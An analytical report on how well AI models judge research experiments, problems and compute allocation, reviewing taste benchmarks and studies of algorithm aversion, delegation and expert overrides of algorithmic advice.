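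Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested how well models could predict the outcomes of experiments they had proposed themselves. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. The models set a threshold for each experiment, estimated how likely it was to pass, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, which a real team would probably never have run.

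The models proposed many worthwhile experiments, but their rankings of them were less useful. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. A model's top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written first. Other AI models rated the experiments' value, so the result also depends on their judgments.

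Different models also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models all began by proposing the same check of a mathematical argument in the appendix, whether they worked alone or as a team. About two thirds of all the experiments extended the paper in question, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. If many teams at a lab let copies of the same model choose their experiments, those teams could all explore the same few options, and a benchmark that scores one run at a time would not detect the overlap.

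*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions from long research and engineering tasks, asking them to choose between two ways forward. Models saw each pair of options in both orders and got credit only if they chose correctly both times. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 59.7% of the time, while guessing independently each time would give 25%. Newer models may well do better on this test too, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a multiplier of only 0.59 on TasteVal.

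### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge which AI safety research proposals deserve to become projects, a decision that comes before choosing experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal got scores from four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

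The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after discussion. The AI has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Human researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion are estimated to score 77%.

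Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how directly a proposal answered the question, even though the instructions told them not to. This mattered most when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but only about four of the other 18, judging by its overall score of 60%. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but a team that has already settled on a problem faces this kind of choice.

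Before the discussions, though, researchers comparing proposals for the same question agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because someone had a clear and confident preference. The models had no similar chance to confer, and a member of the *TASTE* team accepted on the forum LessWrong that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over.

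A commenter there calculated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. OpenAI's leaders may have no more time than that for each project they rank, so the conditions in TASTE could be fairly realistic. The low agreement suggests that such quick rankings depend a good deal on who makes them.

A model that chooses experiments well may not agree with researchers about which projects are worthwhile. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.29 on TasteVal but scored near chance on Baig and colleagues' test of this agreement. Each model's score on that test had a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

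### Picking the question

It is easier to test whether an AI system can judge someone else's proposal than whether it can come up with a good question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried to test how well models come up with questions in political science. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics that paired an important question with a convincing way to answer it. As examples, they gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field who had advised Hall. Graders, some of them AI models and others PhD candidates, then compared AI proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers without knowing which was which.

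The graders judged the design and the question separately. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, situations where chance or an arbitrary rule affects some people and not others, which lets researchers isolate a cause. The models' questions were still mostly worse than Snyder's.

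Political science is very different from training language models, but this result separates choosing a problem from designing a study more clearly than the AI benchmarks do. It also sets a very high standard, because Snyder's best-known papers were selected from a long and successful career. A fairer comparison might use the questions an ordinary professor considers in a typical month, most of which never become famous papers.

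Hall and Myers also found that their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. They suggest that there may be no stable standard for AI to meet, or that people value a question partly because a person asked it. If experts can't agree on which questions are good, a lab that has people choose its research problems can't assume that its leaders have a reliable skill that the AI lacks.

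*IdeaTaste* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with human papers from 2026. Together, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that researchers went on to work on, but rarely included the specific approaches they used. In a blind review, experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the human papers in their chances of success.

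The conflict with SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's test, is smaller than it looks. Predicting what a field will work on doesn't require knowing what it should work on, since much of a field's next year follows from its last. The published papers also had an advantage in the blind review, because the researchers had already run the experiments and ideas that failed were less likely to become papers. However, experts rated the AI ideas that no human paper shared as the weakest, which is some evidence that the models' unusual ideas were mostly poor rather than ahead of their time.

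### Results and opinions as yardsticks

TasteVal scores choices by what happened when the Coder ran the experiments, so a model gets full credit for a choice that works, even if every expert would call it foolish. TASTE and SnyderBench score choices by what people prefer, so they can't show that a model has better judgement than the graders. A model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

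A benchmark can score the same research decision differently depending on whether it uses staff preferences or results. OpenAI's decision to work on reasoning was initially unpopular, so a benchmark based on the staff's preferences at the time would have marked it as a mistake. It would have taken a couple of years for a benchmark based on results to mark it as correct.

Other substitutes for results also have problems. *TastyBench*, an earlier benchmark, asked a model to rank 38 AI papers and compared its ranking with how quickly the papers had gathered citations. But citations depend partly on fashion and the authors' fame. Matching later publications, as *IdeaTaste* does, gives no credit for a good idea that everyone else missed.

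AI does best on the choices that are easiest to check, but it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from differences in how well the choices can be checked. Models may be worse at picking problems than at picking experiments. The tests of problem selection could also be too noisy and too dependent on human opinion to detect the skill models have. A lab should treat the weak scores on TASTE and SnyderBench as a lack of evidence for deferring to AI, not as proof that its own leaders would choose better.

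Quick, clear results also make a skill easier to train. The *TASTE* team member expects labs to build tests of research taste with checkable answers and train models against them. It is uncertain how well this skill will carry over to questions without checkable answers. If it carries over poorly, the gap between choosing experiments and choosing problems could widen even as models improve at both.

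### Which choices AI is ready for

Experiment selection is the only one of the three kinds of choice where there is now good support for deferring to AI, and only when the experiments are small, the results are quick and the team trusts the score. In those cases, the best model matches or beats strong experts at a small fraction of the cost. A team could reasonably let it choose the small trial runs that come before a large experiment, provided that someone insists on repeated runs to measure noise. This support doesn't extend to choosing the 100-GPU-day experiments themselves, because no published test comes near that scale.

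The evidence supports asking AI for advice on which problems to study. Kanke's models produced many worthwhile ideas at little cost, and *IdeaTaste* suggests that models can predict roughly where a field is heading. But nobody has shown that a lab would get better research by letting an AI, rather than its own leaders, choose its problems, and people have done better in the tests that come closest to measuring this.

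Compute allocation is harder still to assess, because no published benchmark tests how well an AI divides a lab's chips among competing projects. TasteVal's Researchers budget their 40 hours, but they spend all of them on one problem. Kanke's models ranked five experiments, which is a little like ranking projects, but their rankings were not measurably better than the order in which they had written the experiments. The 74 TASTE pairs that came from different questions are perhaps the closest to the comparisons an executive makes when allocating compute. Fable 5 scored 69% on those pairs, not far below the human estimate, but that score measures agreement with researchers who had no budget to divide.

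Labs don't appear to rely on AI for these decisions either. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of agents inside four frontier labs, which found no evidence that any of the labs depended on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This is evidence about what the labs permit, and they may have kept these decisions from agents without testing what the agents could do.

A lab could run such a test itself by having an AI rank all 300 projects before the executives do, funding ten that only the AI favoured and ten that only the executives favoured, and comparing the results a year later. With only ten projects on each side, the comparison could still be misleading, and some projects would need more than a year to produce results. The executives would also have to give chips to ten projects they don't believe in while turning down others they do believe in.

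## When people prefer or reject an algorithm's judgement

An executive who turns down a project that an AI favours may be saving the lab from a bad pick or rejecting better judgement than their own. Psychologists study the second possibility by offering people an algorithm that outperforms them and recording how many use it. People prefer the algorithm in some studies and reject it in others. A few conditions explain much of the difference, and they apply unequally to choosing experiments, choosing problems and dividing compute.

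### Losing faith after seeing errors

Five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made the term "algorithm aversion" widely known. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read details of past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had performed relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

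The researchers split the participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers, the second saw the model's predictions and the right answers, the third did both, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then moved on to ten more predictions, each of which earned $1 if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. Participants had to choose in advance whether to use their own predictions or the model's for all ten.

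Among people who saw both sets of practice predictions, the model's were off by an average of 23 percentiles and their own by 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and a stranger, and in a task about airline traffic where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

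The effect isn't always large. The biggest study had 1,036 participants. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to get an answer exactly right, 63% of the people who hadn't seen its predictions bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why people reject an algorithm's judgement. In one study, participants without practice guessed that the model would rank about 30 of the 50 US states exactly right by number of airline passengers. It got six right. AI researchers know that most experiments fail, so they should be less surprised when an experiment chosen by an AI fails.

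Participants also rated the model better at weighing information consistently, and people better at learning from mistakes and finding underappreciated candidates. Finding overlooked ideas is part of research taste, so AI researchers may be especially reluctant to believe that an AI has that taste.

### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far advice moves people instead of asking them to accept or reject it. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and makes a second estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

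weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 on an algorithm's advice and 177 on other people's.

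The difference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers who specialise in judgement to predict the result for romantic attraction, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. They apparently thought algorithm aversion was more general than it is.

But people can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. They would have done best to adopt it outright, a weight of 1, but they gave it 0.34. For advice from one random person, the best weight was about 0.5, and participants gave it 0.24.

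### What separates the two results

Logg and colleagues' participants had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' untrained group, who preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among participants who had seen the model make errors.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how well the model performed, and 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement, and a research lead deciding whether to hand over a choice is usually comparing the AI with themselves.

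Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, looked for a broader rule in 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the decision calls for personal treatment. MIT's account of the research, *How we really judge AI* (2025), lists detecting fraud and sorting large datasets among its examples of tasks where people prefer AI. People resist AI more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

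The 442 results fit this rule. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held and −0.50 in all other cases. If ratings are normally distributed, about 61% of people rating the AI would score it above the human's average in the first case, and about 69% of people rating the human would score them above the AI's average in the second. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, so a survey of lab staff could make them look readier to defer than they are.

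A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). The aversion weakened over time, averaging −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the newer studies, people judged AI about as competent as the human alternative, but their behaviour still slightly favoured the human (−0.19). Aversion was also weaker where AI had limited autonomy (−0.05) than where it had a lot (−0.28), which is consistent with a lab accepting AI advice long before it accepts AI decisions.

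The second meta-analysis also reports smaller effects in more realistic studies, but the evidence for this is weaker. Aversion was −0.16 where participants had a real incentive to choose well and −0.22 elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field studies, and they showed no less aversion than the rest. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots, which drew the most favourable reactions in one and the least favourable in the other. Both meta-analyses are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting the size of any one reaction.

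### The appeal of keeping some control

Much of the resistance disappears if people can change the algorithm's answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had 288 people predict students' results on a maths test. Participants knew that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

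In a later study, people were more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how far they could adjust them hardly mattered. Of those who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% used the model, compared with 68% of those who could move them by up to 2 and 47% of those who couldn't move them at all. People allowed 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only about 5 on average.

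The form of control did affect accuracy. In one of the studies, some participants could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount. They used the model as readily as people who could make only small changes, but their results were no better than those of people who had to either accept the model as it was or not use it. A researcher who replaces two experiments on an AI's list is making the larger kind of change, while one who trims each experiment's budget by 5% is making the smaller kind.

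Letting people adjust a model's forecasts also made some of them more willing to use the model without adjustments later. In the last study, participants used the model for ten forecasts and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to rely on the model alone the second time, compared with 12% of those who had to use them unchanged. Most still wanted a say, but if researchers react similarly, they will choose to accept an AI's proposals unedited sooner at a lab that lets them make edits than at one that imposes the AI's choices from the start.

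Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the core experiment with 280 people predicting bicycle rentals. Being able to adjust the model's predictions again made people more willing to use it. Showing them how the model reached its predictions had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Editing could also improve accuracy. Sixty-eight participants were more accurate than the model, and all but one of them had seen its predictions.

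People also give up money to keep control when no algorithm is involved. In Owens, Grossman and Fackler's *The Control Premium* (2014), participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but based on their own estimates of who would be right, they would have maximized their expected earnings by doing so 56.4% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings for control.

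In *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2016) found that participants paid to choose for themselves even though they had all the information they needed to earn the most. Overconfidence couldn't explain this behaviour in their experiment. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) likewise found that people value the right to decide beyond what it earns them. Groups vary more. In experiments, teams that agreed easily placed little or no extra value on keeping a decision, while teams that quarrelled placed a very high value on it.

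A premium of 8% to 15% would delay a handover only while the AI's advantage is small. Claude Opus 5.5 saved more than half the compute on TasteVal, far more than most people would give up to keep control, but some might forgo its 14% higher final scores. This comparison is rough because the quiz bets and the research scores aren't on a common scale, but it suggests that labs short of compute have more reason to give up control than labs looking for better final results.

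### Delegating investments

Investing is the most similar to allocating compute of the tasks studied in the laboratory. An investor divides a limited sum among uncertain options, some of which will lose money, and nobody can know in advance which division is best.

Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants showed no sign of algorithm aversion. They cared about returns and had no strong preference for either manager. Both options meant giving up control, so the experiment shows how people choose between two delegates. Its finding is relevant to a lab's board choosing between an AI and a newly hired research director, but not to an executive deciding whether to hand over decisions they now make themselves.

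Other results are less favourable to AI. In an exploratory comparison, participants in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) entrusted somewhat less money to AI advisers than to a human one (d = −0.27). Certifying or mathematically verifying the AI made no detectable difference to the amounts. *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub* (2024) found that people became less willing to use a demonstrably better algorithm when a decision could lose them money. This could apply to AI labs, which can lose everything they spend on most projects competing for compute.

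*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for a lab. Participants were 400 South Korean employees, who divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choices. Two OpenAI models had produced these recommendations from identical information.

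The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. If the aggressive advice put 80% of the money in risky products and the conservative advice 20%, people who saw the aggressive advice would end up with about 22 percentage points more in risky products. Of the participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway. A short explanation of the reasoning made no detectable difference.

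An AI adviser could have the same partial influence on how a lab allocates compute. If two models recommended allocations for a team that differed by 1,000 chips, then at the same rate the executives' final allocation would differ by about 370 chips depending on which model they had consulted, even though they made the decision themselves. The influence could be greater if the executives saw the AI's ranking before forming their own view. The pension savers had chosen a portfolio before getting advice, whereas an executive with eight minutes for a project may have no prior opinion.

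Outside the laboratory, people mostly carry out decisions themselves. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini from 6,304 users in the United States and India. Users often asked for financial information and help forming a judgement, but rarely asked the chatbot to carry out a financial decision. This may partly reflect what the products could do rather than what people wanted.

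### Predictions for the three kinds of choice

| What affects acceptance | Experiment selection | Problem selection | Compute allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is better | Growing, for small experiments with clear scores | Weak | Weak, with no benchmark to settle it |
| Wish for personal treatment | Low | High where people's own ideas and careers are involved | High among teams that could lose chips |
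| Visible errors | Frequent, within days | Rare, after years | Rare, because refused projects produce no results |
| Ease of small adjustments | High | Moderate | High |
| Value of keeping control | Fairly low | High | High, especially where leaders disagree |
| Predicted course | Early handover through editable lists | AI advice for a long time | Strong AI influence well before formal authority |

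Experiment selection should pass to AI first, because it comes closest to meeting Qin and colleagues' two conditions and a researcher can easily change an AI's list. But errors show up quickly, so a team may lose patience if eight of an AI's ten experiments find nothing, even if nine of its own ten would have found nothing. Labs are therefore likely to begin with AI proposals that researchers can edit. Edits should become rarer as people get used to the proposals, and the AI will be choosing experiments in practice before anyone changes the formal rule.

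People doubt AI's ability to choose research problems, and results come too slowly to change their minds. Slow results also reduce the chance of the sudden loss of trust that Dietvorst and colleagues observed. Researchers will most likely keep making the decision themselves but move partway towards what the AI suggests.

A lab might hand over problem selection too early. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what generative AI would choose in economic decisions that had no single correct answer. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. A research leader who makes the same mistake could let an AI choose problems in the belief that it shares the lab's priorities, and might take years to find out that it doesn't.

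Compute allocation has most of the features that lead people to reject an algorithm's judgement. Giving chips to one project can mean taking them from another, and the people who lose them will want a person to hear their case. In an online hiring experiment, workers more often chose a manager than an algorithm to decide between them and a competitor. Some allocations are also moral choices, such as how to divide compute between safety research and products. People find it less acceptable for an algorithm to exclude controversial companies from a portfolio than for a fund manager to do so. Leaders will probably continue to sign off on the allocation even when most of it follows an AI's ranking.

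These predictions would be wrong if a lab gave an AI binding authority over whole teams' shares of compute while researchers still picked their own small experiments. In that case, cost, secrecy or the preferences of one powerful executive would have mattered more than the psychology. Whether labs will hand over problem selection or compute allocation first is much less certain, because the experiments give reasons for delay in both cases but no way to compare them.

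### Lay people, small stakes and no rivals

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers who made one choice or a short series of choices for a bonus of a few dollars. In the 2015 experiments, the largest possible bonus was $10. Frontier researchers know far more about AI, choose repeatedly and have much more to gain or lose.

Repeated success should make people more willing to delegate to an AI, but slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed an AI was accurate. New evidence moved these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, prescribes. If the evidence justified going from 50% to 60%, people would stop at about 55%. A team lead who learns at this rate might need roughly a year of results to become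 as convinced as they should have been after six months. That delay is tolerable for experiment selection, which has 120 outcomes a year, but very long for problem selection.

Experts may be less willing to take advice from AI. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 US national security professionals on forecasts that included geopolitical events. Ordinary participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people, but the professionals gave little weight to either. Discounting the algorithm's advice made them less accurate than the ordinary participants. Knowing about AI may not prevent researchers from doing the same, since AI literacy had no reliable effect on delegation in the belief-updating experiments. However, the study of professionals was a survey of only 70 people, answered for a chance to win an iPad, so it is weaker evidence than field studies of professionals at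 work.

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments judged fixed formulas, and they were right that a fixed formula doesn't learn from its mistakes. But an AI lab replaces its models every few months, so a poor choice by one model is weak evidence about its successor. Researchers who know this could forgive an AI's errors more easily than the experiments suggest. The newer meta-analysis can't show whether they do, because its studies were published by 2023, before agents could run a research project.

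Competition is the largest difference between these experiments and AI labs. A participant who rejects a better algorithm loses a dollar or two, and nobody else gains from the mistake. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) did include rivals, with participants setting prices for competing firms. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm, so this effect of control also appears in a market. But every participant faced competition, so the experiment can't show whether rivals make people delegate more.

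Aversion to algorithms' judgement would probably fade sooner in AI labs than laboratory studies suggest, at least for the choice of experiments. A team that needs twice as much compute as a rival to reach the same result will notice, and its leaders will ask why. Competition would put much less pressure on labs to let AI choose research problems, because a rival's success with AI-chosen problems would take years to become clear and could always have another explanation.

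## How experts treat algorithmic advice in their own work

Most participants in the laboratory studies had no professional reputation at stake and no information that the algorithm lacked. A researcher at an AI lab has a reputation and years of experience, and may have good reasons to reject an AI's choice of experiment. Studies of experts at work give some idea of how often experts are right to reject algorithmic advice. They also bear on whether a researcher who sometimes overrules an AI chooses better than the AI alone, which TasteVal couldn't show.

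### Hiring managers and merchants

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test, and an algorithm turned their answers into a green, yellow or red score. Managers saw the scores but could hire whomever they liked.

The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. A manager made an exception by hiring an applicant while a higher-scoring one from the same pool went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

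New hires stayed about a quarter longer after firms introduced the test. This was useful because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) than at one whose managers often did (the 90th).

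Managers who often override a test may know a lot about the applicants or may simply be biased. To separate these explanations, the economists wrote down what a manager wants from a hire:

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here, a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that makes the manager favour the applicant, such as shared interests or a mistaken idea of what makes a good worker. The manager's bias, k, runs from 0 to 1. The manager also has a private impression of a, for instance from an interview. A more accurate impression and a larger bias both lead to more exceptions, but only the more accurate impression leads to better hires. Since managers who made more exceptions got worse hires, bias or error probably explains many of the exceptions. For an AI researcher, b might include having thought of the idea or needing a result for a paper.

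The firms didn't assign managers at random. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Exceptions also didn't bring in more productive workers at the firms that measured hourly output.

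Merchants at a car parts retailer did somewhat better. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a data-driven tool flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants could override it to keep them on the shelves. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

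A growing product has a short sales history, so a tool that learns from past sales has less data to learn from, and a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful. The same may be true in research. A researcher will find it hard to improve on an AI with data from thousands of experiments on selecting training data, but may have more to add on a method that is two months old.

Experts may also override an algorithm because their goals differ from the one it was designed to pursue. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* found that supermarket managers consistently changed the orders an automated system advised. The system minimised costs as its designers had defined them, so managers with different incentives have reason to change its orders even if it calculates correctly. A team lead with a deadline to ship a model might similarly override an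 AI that picks experiments to raise a benchmark score.

### College advisers and admissions readers

Georgia State University ran a randomised trial of an advising programme in which software flagged students at risk of failing. The algorithm estimated how much support a student needed but did not recommend what to do, so advisers had nothing to override. They chose from about twenty kinds of help, such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to a careers counsellor. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher among students in the programme.

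Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for signs that the five advisers had used information the algorithm lacked. The researchers tested whether the help a student received was related to later grades and enrolment, even among students who looked alike in the university's data. Five kinds of help were, and they made up about two thirds of the advisers' interventions. The researchers call these interventions plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes support this reading, since they mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

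The test can't prove expertise, though. If one kind of help raised every student's grades equally, advisers who chose students by drawing lots would still pass. Schechtman and colleagues show that observational data alone can never settle whether advisers have expertise. The programme had a significant benefit at only one of the eleven institutions that tried it, so its success at Georgia State may have depended on the staff or circumstances there.

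An algorithm's exact score had little effect on admissions officers' decisions at a selective US university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two similarly accurate models to predict who would be admitted. More than 70% of applicants ranked in a different tenth under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. Seeing the more favourable score didn't meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

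The pension savers in the previous section moved a good part of the way towards whichever recommendation they saw. The admissions officers gave their score little weight. They had essays and recommendation letters to read and an established way of judging them, and the university had described the score as a rough signal. A lab's executives could treat an AI's project rankings the same way, and the AI would then have much less influence on compute allocation than the pension experiment suggests. But nobody can say whether the officers were right, because admissions has no agreed measure of a correct decision.

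Some field evidence shows experts catching an algorithm's errors. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on a child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the displayed risk score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff apparently noticed facts that contradicted the score. But in a Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied, judges overrode the recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, a pattern that is hard to attribute to better information.

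### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

The clearest evidence on how experts combine their own judgement with an AI's comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various conditions. Depending on the case, the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared their answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

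The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, although it was given only the X-ray. Yet showing radiologists its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though it reduced the gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%. The estimates helped when they gave a condition a very low probability but did harm when they were uncertain. The radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked, since clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

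Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes, the first of which is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fits the data, a radiologist's final estimate follows this rule:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient didn't. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of 8. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, but under the fitted rule the radiologist would say about 34%.

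The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so if both detect a faint shadow, the AI's prediction adds little. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were separate from theirs. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they typically raised their own estimate, though combining the two correctly would have lowered it.

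A researcher and an AI that read the same training logs could easily make this second mistake. If both like an experiment because of the same jump in a curve, their agreement is weak evidence that the jump is real. The jump might be noise, which the best TasteVal experts checked for and the models seldom did.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer. The AI in the experiment is an old image classifier that gives probabilities without reasons, whereas a modern agent could discuss its choice with the expert. But the experiment shows that a professional can know things the AI doesn't, receive good advice, take some of it, and still perform no better than without it.

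### When better AI makes experts less careful

Experts can also follow an AI too readily. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each assessed applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Each recruiter worked without AI or with one of three AIs of different quality. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was and had eight practice rounds with feedback.

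Recruiters can be expected to be careless because checking takes effort, so they will check only if the chance of catching an error is high enough. Suppose a recruiter checks only when doing so would lower the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's advice has a 25% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks it and may correct it. If the chance is 5%, checking cannot lower it by that much, so the recruiter accepts the advice, including any errors. A better AI can therefore make the final decision less accurate if checking is reliable enough.

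| AI the recruiter worked with | Followed its advice | Recruiter's decisions that were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They were also more accurate on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account, though this difference was only borderline significant. The two groups did not detectably differ in how often their decisions were right. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions by giving its staff a worse AI.

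The figures also support nearly the opposite conclusion, that the recruiters followed the AI too rarely. Those with the 85% accurate AI rejected its advice on about 26 of every 100 applications and were right on about 74. If they had always followed it, they would have been right on 85. About 18 of the 26 rejections must therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time, which caused nearly all their errors. They may have been careless, but following the AI more often would have helped them more than paying closer attention did.

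An almost perfect AI raised accuracy by 14 percentage points among recruiters with little experience of AI advice, but by only 8 among those with a lot. The groups were small, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the result gives little reason to hope that being used to AI will make AI researchers defer to it at the right moments.

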